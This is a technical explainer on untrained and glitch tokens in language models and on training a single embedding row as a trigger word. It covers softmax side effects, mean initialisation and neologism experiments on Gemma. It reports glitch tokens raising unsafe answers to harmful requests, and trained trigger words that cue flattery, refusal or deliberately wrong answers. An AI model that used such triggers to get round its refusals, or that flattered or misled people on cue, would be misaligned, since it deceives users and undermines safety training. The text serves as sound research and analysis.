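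Other reports suggest that untrained tokens may not be the only cause of these failures. In *NaN during llama3 finetuning*, a user got NaN values with the instruct model, and Unsloth's repair of untrained tokens didn't help. In *Update post-processor to add bos*, a user fine-tuning the base model got an infinite gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) until a fix made the tokenizer add the start-of-text marker before each example. However, Unsloth saw almost no difference between training with and without this marker.

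The missing marker and the zero rows could be parts of the same problem. If a training example in the conversation format lacks its start-of-text marker, it begins with a role marker, whose row is zero in the base model. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention adds nothing to the zero vector. The MLP adds nothing either, because it has no constant terms. The vector stays at zero through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, and during backpropagation the gradient is multiplied by 316 in every layer. The learned matrices may shrink it, but if the net effect were a tenfold increase per layer, the gradient would grow by a factor of 10^32. Computing the gradient norm involves squaring the gradient, and the square would exceed the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold, about 3 × 10^38, so the norm would come out as infinity.

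This would also explain why the larger model causes less trouble. A vector with entries of 0.0001 needs to grow only about thirtyfold before ε stops mattering, so the compounding would end early. The explanation would also fit Unsloth's test if the examples in that test began with ordinary words or the rows had already been repaired. But it is a derivation and depends on the unverified assumption that the affected examples began with a role marker. The claim that Llama 3's untrained rows cause NaN gradients is plausible, but the evidence consists of practitioners' reports, without a controlled comparison that changes only these rows.

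### How models respond to glitch tokens

Much more evidence exists about tokens that a model has seen too rarely. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to them in 2023 with a series of blog posts about "SolidGoldMagikarp" and similar tokens in GPT models. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) surveys this and later work, and lists irrelevant answers, misread meanings, refusals and offensive output among the symptoms.

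Fan and colleagues give new examples from the 685-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3-0324. When asked to repeat "Azalera", it produced "saysay", and for "ennettuna" it produced "abcabcabcabc". When asked for the length of "ennettuna", which has nine letters, it returned 2. It spelled "ispiele" as "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". "Ispiele" is the end of the German word *Beispiele*, meaning "examples", so the model had apparently learned something about the token's meaning but not its spelling.

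A wrong answer can also look plausible. Tang and colleagues asked a model about "fortawesome", a single glitch token, and it described a game about building forts. When they put a space in the middle, which splits the string into ordinary tokens, the model correctly described an icon library. They also cite users' reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

Land and Bartolo tested commercial models by asking them to reformat a list of "passwords" in Python code without changing any of them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o copied many under-trained tokens incorrectly. Some then failed to distinguish the original strings from their own incorrect copies, and others repeated text endlessly. In GPT-4o, one rare Chinese character seemed to make the model end its answer.

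These failures are a reasonable but inexact guide to what an unused token might do. A rare token's row contains a little information, some of it misleading, while a row of zeros contains none, so the model has only the context to indicate which token is there.

### What the repetition test measures

Land and Bartolo's census used three prompts. One describes a device that repeats its input exactly and shows about twenty identical examples with the token. Another asks what the token means, after an example in which an assistant repeats a nonsense word and then says it has no meaning. The last is the token repeated several times. For each prompt, they let the model generate three tokens and recorded the highest probability it gave the tested token at any of those positions. They applied the 1% threshold to the highest value across all three prompts.

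The threshold is deliberately strict, and Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some tokens pass but still cause incorrect behaviour. A token passes if it reaches a probability of 2% on one prompt, even if the model almost always writes something else. The repetitive prompts also make the task easier than ordinary use.

The test can also flag tokens that the model reads correctly, such as start-of-text markers. A model strongly biased towards English may translate a foreign token instead of copying it, or it may copy the word but omit the leading space. The varied spacing and quotation marks in the prompts reduce this second error.

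To repeat a token, a model must both read it and write it, so a failure doesn't show whether the input row or the output row is at fault. The Chinese developer MiniMax met this problem when its model couldn't output the name Ma Jiaqi. The tokenizer has a single token for the given name, and that token's input row had a normal length. MiniMax concluded that the model had learned the token adequately in pretraining and attributed the failure to later forgetting. If a trigger only appears in prompts, the model doesn't need to produce it, and a better test would be whether the model can distinguish it from other tokens in the input.

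Some later detection methods use more than copying tests. In 2024, Li, Liu and colleagues sorted glitch tokens by symptom and searched for them using their tendency to cluster among the embeddings. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) searches for tokens that maximise the entropy of the model's next prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible tokens. Across ten models, this method found glitch tokens more accurately and with fewer queries than earlier methods. One would also expect high entropy from an input that gives the model very little information.

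### What happens inside the layers

A bad input row could disrupt the model's processing immediately or only in later layers. Fan and colleagues ran prompts with glitch tokens and with an equal number of normal tokens through Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. They compared the two sets of activations at each part of each layer using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other. The distance was much larger in the MLP than in the output of attention, and it increased in deeper layers. Activations often grow with depth, so part of the increase may reflect scale rather than a growing error.

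Attempts to repair glitch tokens test this more directly. *GlitchProber* (2024) selects MLP neurons in the middle of the model that are almost always active or almost always inactive for normal tokens, and pushes them back to their usual level when a glitch token appears. It reports an average repair rate of 50%. Fan and colleagues trained small added matrices in the MLPs of later layers, such as layers 19 to 28 of Llama 2 7B, and switched them on only for prompts with glitch tokens. This repaired an average of 87% of the tokens across five models.

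If a correction that late can recover the right string, the hidden state must still contain enough information to identify the token. But Fan and colleagues trained the added matrices on the same glitch tokens they later tested, so part of the success may be memorisation. Tang and colleagues used ten models and a test that also required spelling and counting. They measured a lower average of 71% for this method and 25% for *GlitchProber*'s method.

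Tang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the fault lies in the token's own vector. Without changing the models, they replaced each glitch token in the prompt with other tokens that spell exactly the same text, searching for the best replacement each time. This repaired 85% of the glitch tokens, so the models could handle most of these strings when they were encoded as tokens with well-trained embeddings.

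On passages containing glitch tokens, the replacement also lowered the loss on the 32 tokens after the replaced one by 3.8% on average, so a bad row makes the text that follows somewhat harder to predict. Accuracy on questions about neighbouring normal tokens changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The effect on trained refusals was larger. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, 23.4% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 6.1% after the replacement.

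## If only one token's row is trained, which other outputs change?

To change a model as little as possible, a developer can freeze every weight except one token's vectors. The softmax formula then determines most of the effect on other outputs. That effect depends on whether the model ties its input and output embeddings, which of the token's rows the developer trains, and whether the token is in the prompt.

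For example, in a model small enough to check by hand, each hidden state has two numbers. The vocabulary has three ordinary words, A, B and C, with output rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and an unused token with output row (−2, −1), which will be the trigger. On one clean prompt (one without the trigger), the final hidden state is (2, 1). Its dot products with the output rows give logits of 2, 1 and 0 for the words and −5 for the trigger, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% and 0.06%.

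### Training only the input row of an untied model

In an untied model, the developer can train the trigger's input row and leave its output row alone. Every prompt without the trigger then produces exactly the same output as before, because the model looks up input rows only for the tokens in the prompt. Every layer therefore receives the same numbers and applies the same weights. In the small model, the hidden state stays at (2, 1) and the four output rows don't change, so the four probabilities stay the same.

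This is true however far the input row moves, so it doesn't need to be tested on clean prompts. But it assumes that the training software leaves all other weights unchanged, which common tools don't always do.

The guarantee applies to one prediction at a time. When a model writes an answer, each token it generates is added to its input. If it generated the trigger, the trained row would enter the input, and the rest of the answer could change. But training hasn't changed the trigger's probability, so this almost never happens with an unused token. If that probability were one in a billion per token, the trigger would appear in about one of every two million 500-token answers.

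### How a changed output row affects every other probability

Training raises the score of the trigger's output row when the trigger is one of the tokens the model is trained to predict. A developer may want this, as Maghoumi did when trying to get Llama 3 to mark passages with reserved tokens. It can also happen by accident if the training software computes the loss on the prompt as well as the answer, because the trigger then counts as a correct next token.

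On a clean prompt, the hidden state h is still the same as before, and so are the logits of all the ordinary tokens. Only the trigger's logit moves. Write t for the trigger and R for the sum of the exponentials of all other logits. Then

p_i = exp(h·u_i) / (R + exp(h·u_t))

1 − p_t = R / (R + exp(h·u_t))

Dividing one by the other gives p_i / (1 − p_t) = exp(h·u_i) / R. The right-hand side doesn't contain the trigger's row, so it has the same value before and after training. If p' stands for a probability after training, then for every token i other than the trigger

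p'_i = p_i · (1 − p'_t) / (1 − p_t)

Every other token's probability is multiplied by the same factor. If training raises the trigger's logit in the small model from −5 to 1, the trigger's probability rises from 0.06% to 19.7% and the others are multiplied by 0.804. A falls from 66.5% to 53.4%, B from 24.5% to 19.7% and C from 9.0% to 7.2%, so A is still 2.7 times as likely as B.

Since the probability ratios between ordinary tokens stay fixed, so does their order. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, therefore gives the same result on a clean prompt unless the trigger itself is the most likely. That would happen at a trigger logit of 3, with 64.4% for the trigger and 23.7% for A, but not at a logit of 1.

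Sampling is not protected in this way, because any change in the trigger's probability slightly changes all the others. The most direct harm is that the model sometimes writes the trigger. If the trigger's probability were one in 10,000 at each step, about 5% of 500-token answers would contain it, and the model would generate the rest of each of those answers with the trigger in its context.

The effect on sampling depends on how the choice of tokens is restricted. Top-k sampling chooses among the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If the trigger is not among them before or after training, the common factor cancels and the sampling probabilities stay the same. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach a total of, say, 90%. In the small model, A and B initially reach 90.9%, so the sampler never picks C. If the trigger's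 probability rose to just 2%, A and B would total 89.2%, and C would join the set. The sampler would then pick C about 9% of the time, even though it never picks the trigger.

The ranking of whole sequences can also change, even though the ranking of ordinary tokens stays the same at every step. The factor in the formula depends on the context, so an answer loses more probability if the trigger has become likely at some point along it. This can affect beam search, which ranks partial answers by total probability, and the many multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities of full answers.

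If the trigger is never a correct next token in the fine-tuning data, its output row gets only the push described earlier, and its probability falls in contexts like those in the data. The other tokens' probabilities then rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p_t), where p_t is the trigger's probability before training. If p_t was one in a billion, they rise by at most about one part in a billion.

### Tied embeddings turn an input change into an output change

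In a tied model, the developer can't train the input row alone. Suppose the small model's trigger has the single vector (−2, −1) for both purposes, and training adds a change δ to it so that the model reads the trigger as intended. On any clean prompt, the trigger's logit then moves by h·δ. The hidden state and the other logits stay as they were, so the formula above still applies, with

p'_t = p_t·exp(h·δ) / (1 − p_t + p_t·exp(h·δ))

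If δ = (1, 4), then on the clean prompt h·δ = 2·1 + 1·4 = 6, which raises the trigger's logit from −5 to 1 and its probability to 19.7%. The other words lose as much probability as they did when the developer trained the output row, although this time the training wasn't meant to make the model write the trigger. Doubling δ would raise the logit to 7 and the probability to 99%.

The training loss partly limits how likely the trigger can become, because the gradient that kept the token improbable in pretraining gets stronger wherever the trigger becomes likely. But this works only for hidden states that occur in training, and if every example contains the trigger, they all come from triggered prompts. Suppose the hidden state there is (4, −1). The change to the row adds 4·1 − 1·4 = 0 to the trigger's logit, which stays at −7. The loss therefore doesn't reflect the trigger's higher score on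 the clean prompt, where it has become as likely as B.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers and share a large average component, so a change to the row that raises the trigger's logit on triggered prompts should also raise it somewhat on clean ones. An unused token starts with a very low probability, which leaves some room for this. If it starts at one in a billion, h·δ has to reach about 16 before the trigger gets 1%. That is easier to reach when hidden states are longer. If they have length 100, a change of length 1 needs a cosine of only 0.16 with the hidden state.

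Shortening the vector can also be harmful. If a trigger has a logit of −20 on some prompt, halving its vector's length raises the logit to −10, and shrinking the vector to zero raises it to 0. In a tied model, weight decay alone can therefore make an unused token more likely during fine-tuning.

### When the trigger is in the context

None of these guarantees applies after the trigger has appeared, because every later position can attend to it. This changes the hidden state and therefore every logit. If the trigger moves the small model's hidden state from (2, 1) to (0, 2), the logits of A, B and C become 0, 2 and 0. B is now the most likely word, and the probabilities have not all changed by the same factor.

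| Small model | A | B | C | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt before training | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.06% |
| Clean prompt, untied, only the input row trained | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.06% |
| Clean prompt, trigger's logit raised to 1 | 53.4% | 19.7% | 7.2% | 19.7% |
| Clean prompt, trigger's logit raised to 3 | 23.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% | 64.4% |
| Trigger in the context, output rows unchanged | 10.5% | 77.6% | 10.5% | 1.4% |

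A trigger is meant to cause this kind of change, but the arithmetic doesn't limit the change to the behaviour the developer wanted. A trigger for code-only answers might also make the code worse or change which requests the model refuses. The effect can continue after the message that contained the trigger, because the trigger is still in the conversation when the model answers a follow-up question.

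If a rare token has real uses, training its row as a trigger also overwrites the information the row held for those uses. For example, "ruptions" is a fragment left over from the tokenizer's merges that appears in "corruptions". If a developer trains it as a trigger, the model loses the information that helped it recognise "corruptions".

The trigger can fire even if no user types the word. With untied embeddings and an unchanged output row, the model still generates "corruptions" on clean prompts as often as it did before. The generated token then becomes part of the input, where its trained row can trigger the behaviour mid-sentence. This is too unlikely to matter much for an unused token, but it can happen with a rare one whenever the subject comes up. Outputs on clean prompts are therefore guaranteed to stay the same only up to and including the first "corruptions".

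### Hewitt's demonstration with GPT-2

John Hewitt's 2021 note, *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, is the clearest early demonstration that a single row can ruin every output. Users had already reported the problem and Eric Mitchell had suggested a workaround, but Hewitt explained why it happened.

Hewitt added three names from *The Lord of the Rings* to the vocabulary of GPT-2 small, a model with about 125 million parameters. The software filled their rows with small random numbers, and Hewitt did no further training, so the original weights were unchanged. When prompted with the start of a sentence about why dogs are great, which contained none of the new names, the model continued with "Aragorn" four times, "Frodo" once and "Aragorn" again.

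To measure the damage, Hewitt used the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of p_i/p'_i over the old distribution. Let Z be the sum of the exponentials of the n old logits, and let e be the new word's row. Adding the word increases the denominator of the softmax from Z to Z + exp(h·e), so for every old word

p_i / p'_i = (Z + exp(h·e)) / Z = 1 + exp(h·e)/Z

This ratio is the same for all old words, so averaging its logarithm changes nothing:

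KL = log(1 + exp(h·e)/Z)

For a row of zeros, exp(h·e) = 1 and the divergence is log(1 + 1/Z). This is negligible when Z is large but grows without bound as Z approaches zero, which happens when all the old logits are large negative numbers.

Hewitt computed this value for many prefixes of Wikipedia text. For GPT-2 small, the divergence was near zero for some prefixes but very large for many others. Some values of Z were so small that the logarithm failed, so Hewitt added 10^−30 to each of them. That capped the divergence at about 69 nats, and a group of prefixes reached the cap, where the probability of every old word has fallen by a factor of 10^30. For GPT-2 large, all the divergences were around zero. The formula therefore accounts for why GPT-2 small broke and GPT-2 large didn't. It doesn't explain why pretraining left their logits at such different levels, and Hewitt's best guess was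 an accident of optimisation.

The same problem appeared in a newer model, Gemma 2B. In *Note on adding new elements to the vocabulary*, Hewitt, posting as johnhew, reported that the model gives almost all probability to a newly added token, so fine-tuning starts with a huge loss. Someone apparently from the Gemma team replied, wondering whether the vocabulary of 256,000 tokens makes this worse. The formula suggests the opposite, because more tokens at the same logit give a larger Z. With all logits at −20, Z is about 0.0001 for 50,000 tokens and 0.0005 for 256,000. The reply's point about top-p sampling is better supported, because with a 90% threshold, a new token that has more than 90% of the probability is the only candidate left.

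Developers who use a reserved token avoid the problem if they leave its output row alone, because pretraining has pushed that token's logit down along with the others. Resetting the row to zeros or small random numbers, so that the trigger starts untrained, can still cause it. In a model like GPT-2 small or Gemma 2B, the reset would reproduce Hewitt's result with a previously harmless token.

### Why the mean is a safe starting value

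Hewitt's remedy was to set the new row to the mean μ of all n existing rows. Its logit is then the average of the existing logits. The exponential function curves upwards, so the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality):

exp(h·μ) ≤ (1/n) Σ_j exp(h·u_j) = Z/n

Putting this into the formula for the divergence gives

KL ≤ log(1 + 1/n)

In Hewitt's note, this last line has an equals sign, but it's an upper bound, with equality only when all the old logits are the same. In the small model without its trigger, the mean row has a logit of 1 and the divergence is 0.22 nats, while the bound for three words is 0.29. For the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, the bound is 0.00002 nats. The bound holds for every model and every prompt made of old words, however high or low the logits are.

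A low starting probability p doesn't slow down learning. When the new word is the correct answer, training moves its row in the direction of h, with a gradient of length (1 − p)‖h‖. This length is close to its maximum when p is near zero. The note gives its limit as 1, but it should be ‖h‖.

The same argument applies to a trigger that is already in the vocabulary. Resetting its output row to the mean of m other rows limits its probability to at most 1/(m + 1) on any clean prompt. Averaging the first 128,000 rows of Llama 3, as imone did, keeps each repaired token's probability below 0.0008%, though this may still be well above its probability after pretraining. A developer who only needs the trigger as an input has no reason to change its output row if pretraining has already made the token unlikely.

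With k new rows at the mean, the bound rises to log(1 + k/n). Mundra, Kishore and colleagues (2024) added about 25,000 tokens to Llama 2's 32,000 in *An Empirical Comparison of Vocabulary Expansion and Initialization Approaches for Language Models*. The bound for that expansion is 0.58 nats, so the original tokens could in principle lose more than 40% of their probability.

Mundra and colleagues prove a different guarantee, which doesn't weaken as more rows are added. If each new row is in the convex hull of the existing rows, meaning it is a weighted average of them with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, then its logit is the same weighted average of the existing logits and can't exceed the highest of them. Greedy decoding on a prompt of old tokens therefore gives the same output as before. The proof requires ties to go to the old token, because a new row that exactly copies an old one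 is also in the hull and ties with the original wherever the original comes top.

They also prove a partial converse, that a row must lie in the hull if no vector h makes it score above all the existing rows. Real hidden states cover only some of the possible vectors, so a row outside the hull can be harmless in practice. For example, the small model's trigger starts with the row (−2, −1), which is outside the triangle formed by the rows of A, B and C, yet its probability on the clean prompt is 0.06%. Unused tokens in real models probably also have rows that are outside the hull but harmless, since pretraining has pushed those rows away from the directions of the hidden states.

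In a test with Llama 2 7B, mean rows left the continuation of a short English prompt unchanged, and the model scored 77.4 on English question answering before any further training. With random rows, it wrote gibberish, scored 0 on both English question answering and translation, and got 33.3% on a task with three possible labels, the same as guessing.

Mundra and colleagues cite Hewitt's explanation for this collapse, but the cause may be partly different. Hewitt's new rows were close to zero, and their logits were higher than the old ones only because the old ones were so low. The random rows for Llama 2 had larger entries, with a variance of 0.02, and there were 25,000 of them. The highest of 25,000 random logits is typically about four standard deviations above their average, so some new token could have a higher logit than all the real words on almost any prompt, even if the old logits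 were not unusually low.

Neither proof covers a row that leaves the hull during training. The mean is a safe starting point for the row, but in a model with tied embeddings, learning the trigger can move the row outside the hull.

To test fine-tuning, Hewitt added 100 words that are common in Wikipedia articles but that GPT-2's tokenizer splits into pieces. He started the new rows from small random numbers, from zeros, or from the mean with a little noise. He then trained four models for 500 steps, measuring perplexity on held-out text every 20 steps. Starting from the mean led to faster improvement in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and a 125-million-parameter model from EleutherAI. In GPT-2 large, which didn't have the fault, the starting values made no difference. This fits Hewitt's account that the first training steps otherwise go into lowering the new words' probability. The test used one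 collection of text and measured only perplexity, so it doesn't show that starting from the mean produces a better final model.

The bound applies only to the exact mean, so the noise in that test affects the guarantee. Noise ε multiplies the new word's exponential by exp(h·ε). The formula in Hewitt's note uses normally distributed noise with the same covariance as the existing rows. This gives h·ε the same spread as the existing logits, so the new token scores like an existing token picked at random. The note's code, however, multiplies the covariance by 0.00001, which makes the spread about 300 times smaller. If the existing logits have a standard deviation of 3, the scaled noise changes the new word's exponential by about 1%.

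Mean initialisation has since become standard in common software. Hugging Face's *模型* ("Models") documents the Transformers library as of version 4.56.2. When a developer enlarges the vocabulary, the library by default draws each new row from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the old rows. The page cites Hewitt's note and states that the probabilities of generated tokens "won't be affected". That claim is too strong, because any new row with a finite logit takes some probability from the others. How much it takes depends on how far the software scales down the noise, which the page doesn't specify.

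By September 2026, the library had reached version 5.15.1, according to Hugging Face's *Glossary*. Developers who depend on the behaviour can set mean_resizing=True instead of relying on the default. PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, uses the exact mean of all embeddings by default, according to PyTorch's *resize_token_embeddings*, so the bound applies to it directly. Both functions set only the rows they add, so a reserved token, which already has a row, keeps its old values unless the developer changes them.

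### The claim that outputs stay identical

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make the strongest claim about training a single row. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, they teach a model a new word, such as one for requesting longer answers, by training only that word's embedding. Because the rest of the model stays frozen, they write, the method "guarantees identical output when the neologism isn't used".

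Freezing all the other weights doesn't guarantee that other outputs stay the same. The experiments used Gemma 2B, which has tied embeddings, so the new word's vector is also used to compute its logit as a possible output. That vector started as a copy of the one for "Ensure", so before training the new word would have had the same logit as "Ensure" in every context. Where the original model gave "Ensure" a probability of 60%, the expanded model would give 37.5% to each of the two, and the other words would fall from a combined 40% to 25%. Training would then change the new word's logit by h·δ on every prompt, where h is the final hidden state and δ is the change in the new word's vector.

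The appendix gives the missing condition, which is that Hewitt and colleagues set the new word's logit to minus infinity whenever the model generates text. The softmax denominator is then the same as in the original model, so every old word keeps its original probability. With this rule, the claim is correct for any change to the vector, apart from tiny rounding differences that an enlarged matrix can cause. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, the follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), defines the method so that new words can appear in the input but the output remains a distribution over the original vocabulary.

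Barring the model from producing the trigger works almost as well when the trigger is an unused token already in the vocabulary. The original model gave that token a small probability p_t, so barring it divides every other token's probability by 1 − p_t. If p_t is one in a billion, no test could detect the difference. Barring a token like "ruptions" would have a visible effect, because the model would have to spell "corruptions" with different tokens than usual. A developer who wants the model to produce the trigger can't bar it. Hewitt and colleagues expect later work to teach models when to use their new words, and a tied model that can do so no longer has the guarantee.

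## What happens to the new vector as it learns the trigger?

Training only the trigger's row can at most find a vector that produces the behaviour through mechanisms the frozen model already has. Such vectors exist even for very demanding tasks, but they often behave differently from the vectors of ordinary words.

### How much one vector can make a frozen model do

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much text one vector can encode. For each text, they placed one trainable vector in front of it and trained that vector until the frozen model predicted the text's tokens correctly. A vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so the vector could in theory encode about 1,930 tokens. Llama 3.2 1B, which uses vectors of this size, reached 512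 tokens of book text at 99% accuracy, and Llama 3.1 8B, with vectors twice as long, reached 1,568. Pythia-1.4B reached only 160, although its vectors are as long as those of Llama 3.2 1B, so the limit depends heavily on the model.

A behaviour such as answering only in code takes far less information to specify than several pages of exact text. One vector can therefore easily encode it, along with any accidental features the training examples share.

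The 99% figure applies when the model is given the correct earlier tokens at every step. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that the remaining errors cluster at the first two tokens, and that these errors ruin everything that follows when the model writes freely. The researchers instead lengthened the text one token at a time and required perfect reproduction throughout. With this method, the reproduced text averaged 1,438 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and 214 for Gemma 3 4B.

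These vectors interfered with other tasks. In the middle layers they drew 20–60% of the attention. When Tarasov and colleagues put one in front of multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell moderately, even with the original text still in the prompt. When the model had to write its answers, accuracy collapsed almost completely. Blocking attention to the vector in the early layers restored the model's abilities, while blocking it in the late layers, where the vector drew the most attention, had little effect. The heavy attention seems to result from the damage rather than cause it.

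Tarasov and colleagues also compared equally good vectors trained from the same starting point with different learning rates. These vectors ended up far apart and nearly at right angles to one another. If this is also true of triggers, two training runs could produce the same behaviour with very different vectors, and perhaps with different side effects.

### Teaching Gemma a new word

Exact reproduction is an extreme task, and neologism learning is much closer to training a trigger. Hewitt and colleagues froze Gemma-3-4B-IT, a chat model with 4 billion parameters, and added one new embedding row for each of seven behaviours. Each row started as a copy of the row for "accurate" or "single", which they considered neutral. They took 700 training questions from LIMA, a collection of varied requests, and had a stronger model answer each one three times in the desired style. Every prompt included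 the sentence "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap.

Each of these 2,100 examples paired the wanted answer y_c with a rejected answer y_r that showed Gemma's usual behaviour. Let p(y) be the current probability of an answer, p_0(y) its probability before training, and β a constant. With r(y) = β·log(p(y)/p_0(y)) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the loss is

L = −log σ(r(y_c) − r(y_r)) − log σ(r(y_c))

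The first term falls when the wanted answer gains on the usual one. This could happen while both become less likely, so the second term rewards the wanted answer for becoming more likely than it was at the start. (The paper prints one sign differently, apparently by mistake, since the form above is that of DPO, the method it extends.)

The team then tested each word on 100 other questions. The table shows what percentage of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers each new word closed. A value above 100% means the word had a stronger effect than the training answers showed. The last column is for words trained only to make the wanted answers more likely.

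| Behaviour | Usual answers | Training answers | Gap closed | Gap closed, simple loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text (words) | 778 | 1,512 | 36% | 4% |
| Short text (words) | 787 | 90 | 105% | 103% |
| Single sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 98% | 99% |
| Frequent "like" (share of words) | 0.3% | 9.0% | 103% | 30% |
| Flattery (rating, 1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% | 65% |
| Refusal (rating, 1–10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% | 79% |
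| Wrong answer (rating, 1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% | 110% |
| Average | | | 92% | 70% |

The weak result for long text is probably due more to the model than to the vector. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced the new word with a long written instruction to be exhaustive, the instruction closed only 39% of the gap. For five of the other behaviours, they also gave Gemma ten examples in the prompt to explain the word, which closed 46% of the gap on average.

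Results were similar for five more complex behaviours, such as working references to islands into the answer. A stronger model graded the answers from 0 to 2 on several criteria. With the word for references to payments, answers scored 2.00 for including them but only 1.56 for following the user's instruction, so this trigger worked but made the actual answer somewhat worse.

### What the word brings with it

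Gemma could generate descriptions of what the new words meant, although its training examples contained none. It described the answers called for by the "wrong answer" word as incomplete or incoherent, with truncated sentences and missing words. To test such descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, used Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger Google model, to condense the replies into one instruction, and put that instruction in the prompt in place of the word. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average.

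This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears, because Gemma's replies often showed the behaviour as well as describing it. The replies about the "like" word, for example, are full of "like", and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini's summary drew on that repetition.

When the team asked Gemma for single-word synonyms of the single-sentence word, its response defined the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and suggested "lack", among others. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" then cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models in a way that people wouldn't expect. Another suggested synonym, "record", left the length unchanged, so putting an odd word in the sentence doesn't alone explain the effect. Across the seven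 behaviours, the first synonym closed 25% of the gap on average and the best one 39%, but the second figure is inflated because the team picked the best synonym after testing them.

Many of the synonyms seem to come from the row's starting value. The words that trigger wrong answers, frequent use of "like" and flattery all began as copies of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for them include "small" and "tiny", "solitary" and "lone", and "unrivaled" and "unique". The word that triggers short text began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms include "exact" and "precise". A trigger that starts from a real word apparently keeps some of that word's meaning, even after it has fully learned the new behaviour.

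For a developer who wants an isolated trigger, the effect of "lack" is less worrying than it looks. All the old weights stayed frozen, so Gemma must have responded to "lack" this way before training, and outputs without the new word are still identical. Training found a vector that evokes a response some ordinary words already partly evoke. But that response can include more than the developer asked for. The training answers for the "wrong answer" word only had to be incorrect, yet Gemma also associates the word with misspellings and random strings of characters.

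### Use outside the trained sentence

The scores so far come from prompts that use the training sentence. Hewitt and colleagues also tested five of the words in other wordings, in negated requests and in pairs. They compared the original words with versions trained on ten positive and six negated templates, swapping the wanted and rejected answers in the negated examples. For negated requests, the score is 100% minus the share of the gap closed, so higher is always better. The last column adds a penalty on the vector's length, which the next part explains.

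| Test prompts | One template | Many templates | Many templates and length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained sentence | 101% | 94% | 106% |
| One word, varied wording | 75% | 96% | 105% |
| One word, negated | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Two words | 52% | 76% | 54% |
| Two words, one negated | 80% | 76% | 89% |
| Average | 77% | 86% | 89% |

When trained with one template, the word lost about a quarter of its effect if the wording varied, and about half if it shared the prompt with another new word. Negated requests, such as asking for an answer that was *not* flattering, still moved answers an average of 24% of the way towards the behaviour. Using more templates helped in most cases, but the team generally trained these versions for ten times as many steps, which could explain part of the improvement.

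Negating the new word can also work without training on negation. In their earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues taught a Gemma model a word for answers that the model itself would rate highly. When asked for an "extremely not" good answer to a question about tiramisu, the model refused, and it often rated refusals lowest. The effect was modest on average, with ratings of 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely good" answers and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones.

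Mentioning a trigger may not set it off. When asked to list synonyms for the word meant to trigger single-sentence answers, Gemma wrote ten numbered items and a closing question. This is only one example, and in most of the other questions about the words, the prompt also contained the trained sentence. The test templates are all direct requests for a style of answer. None puts the word in a quotation, in the middle of a long document or in an earlier message, where a trigger could also occur in practice.

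New words can weaken one another when used in the same prompt, even if they were trained together. Hewitt and colleagues jointly trained three words, one each for short answers, answers with more numbers, and answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability. The word for numbers worked in 97% of answers when used alone but in 47% when the prompt contained all three words.

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained a separate token to join behaviours. They first trained a vector for each behaviour to reproduce the same model's output probabilities after a written instruction. Then they froze these vectors and trained a vector for "and" on pairs of them, starting it at zero and penalising similarity to the behaviour vectors. The "and" vector also worked for behaviours it had not been trained with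 and for groups of three. This suggests that combining triggers is partly a separate skill, which training vectors one at a time does not encourage.

### Why the vector grows

Hewitt and colleagues noticed that training could make the new vectors unusually long and worried about how the model would handle them. Normalisation may explain the growth, because it makes a vector's direction matter more than its length. If only the direction mattered, lengthening the vector would not change the loss, so the gradient would always be at right angles to the vector. A step at right angles makes a vector longer, by Pythagoras's theorem. For example, a step of 0.3 from a vector of length 0.4 gives a length of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. In real models the raw vector also affects later layers directly, so this is only a partial explanation.

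To limit the growth, Hewitt and colleagues added a hinge loss:

0.1 × max(‖e‖ − 1, 0)

Here ‖e‖ is the new vector's length. The penalty is zero up to a length of 1. Beyond that, it pulls the vector towards the origin with constant force, though the vector can still grow if the main loss pushes harder.

With many templates, the hinge loss raised the score on the trained sentence from 94% to 106%, but nearly all of this gain came from the "like" word, whose score rose from 62% to 116%. The average over all prompt types rose only from 86% to 89%, and the score for two words together fell from 76% to 54%. These experiments don't establish that long vectors did much harm.

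### What a very long vector does in a text encoder

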